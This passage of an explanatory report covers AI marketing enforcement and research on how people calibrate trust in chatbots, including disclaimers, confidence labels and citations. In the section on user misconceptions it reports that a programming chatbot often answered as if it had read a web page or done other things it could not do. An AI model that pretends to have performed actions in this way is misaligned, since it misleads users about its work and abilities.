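Regulators act after a product has been sold, often long after. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, that the company would stop calling its service a robot lawyer. The phrase was still in its app store listings in November 2023, and the FTC did not issue its final order against the company until January 2025. Workado had stopped using its accuracy claim 14 months before the FTC's order against it became final. These cases may deter other companies, but they came too late to help customers who were deciding whether to subscribe in 2023.

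The rule is also strongest against companies that publish numbers. The FTC could compare Workado's 98.3% figure with the students' results and see the difference. If Workado had advertised "the AI detector that writers trust" instead, it could have sold the same tool with much less legal risk. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) warns companies against overstating what their AI does or advertising abilities it doesn't yet have. A cautious marketing department could respond by running better tests or by just deleting the figure.

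A phrase such as "helps you understand your health" is compatible with both the F that ChatGPT gave Geoffrey Fowler and the heart rate chart he found useful. It doesn't specify how many people the product helps, with which questions, or compared with what.

A trial could test the claim that a chatbot helps people understand their health. Researchers could give people their own medical records, let a random half use the chatbot, and ask everyone questions with known answers, such as whether their cholesterol has risen since last year. If the chatbot users did no better, the claim would be hard to maintain. A regulator could demand such evidence, but it would first have to persuade a court that people read the claim as a factual promise. It could base that argument on the principle that companies are responsible for what their marketing implies.

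Pennsylvania has an easier case against Character.ai because its lawsuit concerns how a chatbot presents itself, so the state doesn't need to measure how often the answers are right. Apple's payment, the largest over AI advertising among these cases, also depended on facts that were easy to check, in this case dates that anyone could look up. It is much harder to establish how accurately a chatbot reads a person's own medical records, and so far companies have mostly been able to avoid giving a figure.

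## How people judge a chatbot's abilities, and what corrects them

Companies seldom publish how often their chatbots are right, so people judge a chatbot mostly by the answers it has already given them. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a cholesterol result may then ask the same chatbot about chest pain. That makes sense only if success with one question predicts success with the other, and with language models it often doesn't.

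### What one answer leads people to expect

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people infer from a single answer. Participants in their survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

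For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, apparently because they saw no connection between, for example, a question about a TV sitcom and an arithmetic problem. When they did see a connection, mistakes influenced them more than successes. A program trained on the responses predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty also mattered. A right answer to an easy question about colours hardly affected what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer to the easy question made them more doubtful.

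This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. It works less well for a model whose abilities are uneven. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do a plain arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of the players in one soccer puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and that they keep expecting this even after seeing evidence against it.

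A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who tries the first model soon learns its limit and uses it only for arithmetic, but someone who sees the second solve advanced calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If each user asks 100 questions of every kind the model seems able to handle, the weaker model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The stronger model serves its user worse only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

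The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' results. They repeated the calculation for users who rely on a model only when they think it is at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% likely to be right. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
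| At least 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| At least 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| At least 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| At least 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at 50% and the lowest at 99%, but the reversal is small. The 99% score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. It roughly equals the average doubt people would have had about those questions, which was 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. That one-point gap may be due to chance, because the calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations came from BERT, a small language model trained on the survey responses, and the respondents were not judging GPT-4 by name.

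All eight models are now very old, so the table can't show whether people misjudge GPT-6 or Gemini 4 in the same way. The calculus example still applies to any model that fails where its users don't expect it to.

### Misjudging one's own work and the product's features

People also misjudge how well they have done with a chatbot's help. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments led by Aalto University in Finland, in which about 500 people solved logic problems from the American law school admission test. Half used ChatGPT. Participants also estimated how well they had done, and the researchers paid extra for accurate estimates.

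Participants who used ChatGPT did better than those who didn't, but they overestimated how much they got right. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most. That pattern disappeared with ChatGPT, and the people who considered themselves most knowledgeable about AI were the most overconfident. HIIT doesn't report how large the overestimates were. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and many pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, thinks such short exchanges give people too little to judge their performance by. His colleague Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that chatbots could ask users to explain their reasoning, but the experiments didn't test this.

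Some users are wrong about more basic matters, such as whether a chatbot can open a web page. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) looks for such beliefs in the logs of a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot couldn't search the web, run code, accept files, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so a user who pasted in a web address and asked for a summary of the page was asking for something it couldn't do.

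A language model screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, and the researchers checked the 754 it flagged. They found at least one probable misconception about the chatbot in 450, or 4% of the total. Some of those users may only have been testing the chatbot. But the researchers counted only eight kinds of misconception that are easy to see in a log. They had to drop others; for instance, they couldn't agree on whether someone who asks if a program "works" believes the chatbot has run it.

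The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. It explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations, and in others it responded as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often when the task was easiest to fake. A model can write a believable summary of a web page from the words in its URL, but it can't fake a picture in plain text. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that products should present their features to users outside the conversation.

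Most leading chatbots can now search and run code, so many of the same requests would be reasonable today. Users can still be wrong to assume that their chatbot can do these things, because the features vary between products and plans.

### Ten answers, seven of them right

Someone who overestimates a chatbot can learn to trust all its answers less, or learn to tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, seven of them right. The table compares three readers who each act on the answers they trust and check the rest elsewhere.

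| Reader | Acts on | Right | Wrong | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Wary, but doubts answers at random | 5 | 3.5 on average | 1.5 on average | 5 |
| Discerning | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The wary reader acts on fewer wrong answers than the trusting one only because they act on fewer answers overall. Of the answers the wary reader trusts, 70% are right, the same share as for the trusting reader. The discerning reader checks fewer answers than the wary one and catches more mistakes. General wariness can still be useful, and anyone asking about a dose of medicine should probably check every time, but it takes a lot of effort and doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

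Discrimination measures how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, and it can be calculated for readers as well as for models. If ties count as half, a reader who doubts answers at random scores 0.5 on average, and a reader with perfect judgement scores 1. The discerning reader scores 0.76, with 12 of the 21 pairs of right and wrong answers in the correct order and 8 tied.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used this measure with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read a model's answers and explanations for 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to their answers. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities.

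| | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a discerning reader does, but people who read the models' explanations did only slightly better than chance. These readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Those who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it.

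Participants in the Oxford trial had a similar difficulty, choosing among a model's suggestions hardly better than at random. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so their models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

### Length, voice and the idea of a companion

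Some features of an answer, such as its length, change how much people trust it without helping them judge whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest answers gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the answers without reasons). Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings contributes to the problem, because raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers.

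A voice has a similar effect. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78 with an imitation chatbot that answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People judged the chatbot more human-like and its answers more accurate when it also spoke. Saying "I" made no consistent difference.

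The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, trusted the chatbot less than older people did and rated its answers as less accurate. But speech had much the same effect in every generation, so their lower trust didn't protect them from it. Baby boomers were more likely to say they would check information about medicines and illnesses, while the youngest adults were more likely to say they would check information about cooking.

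General messages about chatbots affect how people use them less than one might expect. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three short videos with the same introduction, conclusion and narrator. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

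The companion video raised viewers' average rating of the models' capacities to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Its viewers gave higher ratings for both emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47). But they didn't trust the models' output more. Their average trust rating was 4.31, compared with 4.77 for people who saw the tool video.

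In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how much 604 new participants relied on a chatbot. Each person watched a video or none, then answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is banned. In all four groups, people chose Theta's answer 74% to 77% of the time, so the videos had no measurable effect on reliance overall.

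The machine video did make people more alert to contradictions. Its viewers accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants. This caution couldn't raise anyone's score, because the researchers had made half of the self-contradictory answers correct. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error, so noticing contradictions may be a useful habit.

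A study of 410 people helps explain why the companion video changed beliefs but not reliance. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that people who considered a model intelligent were much more likely to take its advice. Those who believed it could have experiences, such as emotions, were if anything less likely to do so. These are correlations, so they don't prove that believing a model is intelligent causes people to follow its advice.

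### Warnings

Chatbots now rarely include a medical disclaimer in their answers, but some display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared that line with a series of cards about the risks of using chatbots. They had 500 US residents go through five scripted health conversations. For 116 of them, the line was the only warning. The other 384 first read the cards, each of which described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either risks of language models in general or risks to health, and half of the versions also included cards explaining how the models work.

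The cards lowered trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. The explanations of how models work had no clear additional effect, which suggests that a short lesson on text prediction may not make people more careful.

People's confidence in deciding when to use a language model didn't improve with the cards. It averaged 3.97 without them and 3.85 with them, a difference that could be chance. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. A few drew the wrong lesson, including one who took an example about privacy to mean that the chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records.

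The study didn't test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. People can feel sure about when to rely on a chatbot and still be wrong, and a small loss of confidence may be an improvement for someone who is overconfident. Because all the participants saw the standard line, the study also can't show whether that line has any effect.

After reading the cards, people showed some signs of trusting language models more selectively, which is more useful than distrusting them equally for everything. They leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition such as arthritis. Their preference hardly changed for healthy-lifestyle advice, and they still preferred a language model to web search when they were lonely and wanted company. Zhou and colleagues ran these comparisons as exploratory tests.

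The cards had the largest effect on the trust of people who knew least about language models. Without the cards, those people trusted the models most and felt surest about when to use them. This seems to contradict the Aalto result, in which knowledge of AI went with overconfidence, but the most overconfident participants in that study had rated their own knowledge highly, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave people a test. The test was a rough measure, with only two questions, but someone can easily feel knowledgeable about AI and fail it.

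*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured whether people relied on good advice and rejected bad advice. Its 400 participants received advice from a language model while solving law-school logic problems or estimating quantities from pictures. Some saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, some saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and others got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

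On the logic problems, only the disclaimer clearly improved people's choices. With it, they followed less of the bad advice and more of the good. Highlighting and implied answers made people more willing to reject bad advice, but people also tended to follow less of the good advice. On the picture task, none of these measures clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

So a plain disclaimer can do more than lower trust, but this one did so on only one of two tasks. A review of this research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), is more negative about the same experiment, stressing that the measures generally failed to improve people's reliance and that some participants became more confident after making bad decisions.

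### Confidence displays and sources

Displaying the model's confidence in each answer could show users which answers are likely to be wrong, provided that higher-confidence answers are more often right. A warning under every answer can't do this because it is the same for all of them.

Steyvers and colleagues tested this by rewriting the models' answers to begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. The wording did not depend on the model's internal confidence, so the same answer might sound certain to one reader and doubtful to another. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

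This is the best evidence in these experiments that changing a chatbot's answers can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it comes from a simulation. No participant used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence. The selection also assumes that the product has a good measure of confidence, and models are often overconfident when they predict their own success.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence gave them a better idea of which answers to doubt, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected had been right 39% of the time. The benefit could be larger outside an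 experiment, where someone who doubts an answer about a medicine can ask a pharmacist.

A much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of an unreliable display. The researchers showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong dosage answer recommended starting at 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

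On a five-point scale of accuracy, people who saw one of these labels rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers labelled high-confidence 3.77 on average and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. A meaningless label therefore affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects are small, and a label that people could trust might have a larger effect, but the experiment can't show how much larger.

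Users also interpret "confidence" in different ways. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, people took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer. That person would see an "85%" label as a reason not to check, even though an answer with an 85% chance of being right is wrong about one time in seven.

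Links to sources let readers check a chatbot's claims. The review of AI advisors describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But a link helps only if someone opens it and the page supports the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the claim. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted they wouldn't open a source when in a hurry, and one had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

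Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people who use AI at least monthly and found that about 95% checked a chatbot's answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people always did. Searching online and reading the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. People may check less than they report. In the Aalto experiments, most participants accepted the first reply even though they could earn money for assessing themselves accurately.

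### Seeing a chatbot fail

Learning that an answer is wrong affects trust far more than a label does. After participants gave their first ratings, Warren and colleagues told them whether the chatbot had been right. Trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale among people who learned it was wrong and rose by 0.45 among those who learned it was right. The type of label no longer made a measurable difference. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence sign, so companies have some reason to be modest about the confidence they display.

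People don't always react so strongly to mistakes in everyday use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about hallucinations they had come across. Of these users, 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some said their trust depended on the question. One user said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions in areas they knew nothing about.

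Seeing several failures could in principle teach people where a tool is weak. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, depending on the participant. Some people saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complicated. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for a successful diagram.

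| Failures seen out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool fails as often again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Seeing more failures lowered participants' bids, but by less than you would expect from the last column. That column is only a rough guide, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have expected to write them badly.

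Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures are more surprising. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that could be chance. People may not mind an uneven tool as long as its pattern is clear, just as they accept that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at language. The pattern in this experiment was fairly easy to notice because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. A chatbot's mistakes with health records aren't ordered that way, and the user may never learn of them. The average bids also measure general willingness to use the tool, and don't show whether people had learned which diagrams it would get wrong.

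### How long a lesson lasts

These experiments measured people's reactions within a single session. The average participant spent 24 minutes on the study by Zhou and colleagues and less than seven on the screenshot experiment. Chen and colleagues got the same effect on beliefs nine months later, but with new participants, so their result doesn't show whether the companion video's effect lasts. A disclaimer that helps at first may go unnoticed after months of use.

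Logs of real conversations cover longer periods and more natural use, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they record what users type next and little about what users privately believe or later decide. A man who stops writing after an answer about his heart rate may have been reassured, or he may have called his doctor.

Participants in the experiments also had little at stake. They judged trivia, exam questions, diagrams and scripted health conversations, and none uploaded their own records. People with a personal interest in the answer might check it more carefully, or might more readily believe the answer they hoped for.

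A more direct remedy would be to teach people which tasks a chatbot does badly and then test whether they use it more selectively. The risk cards come closest to this, because they shifted preferences for only some health tasks. However, they described kinds of harm rather than kinds of task. Anthis and colleagues propose experiments that vary how easily people can learn a tool's pattern of errors, which would help show whether such teaching can work.

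The lessons would also need regular updates. A warning from 2025 that chatbots can't read clocks was already too strong a year later.
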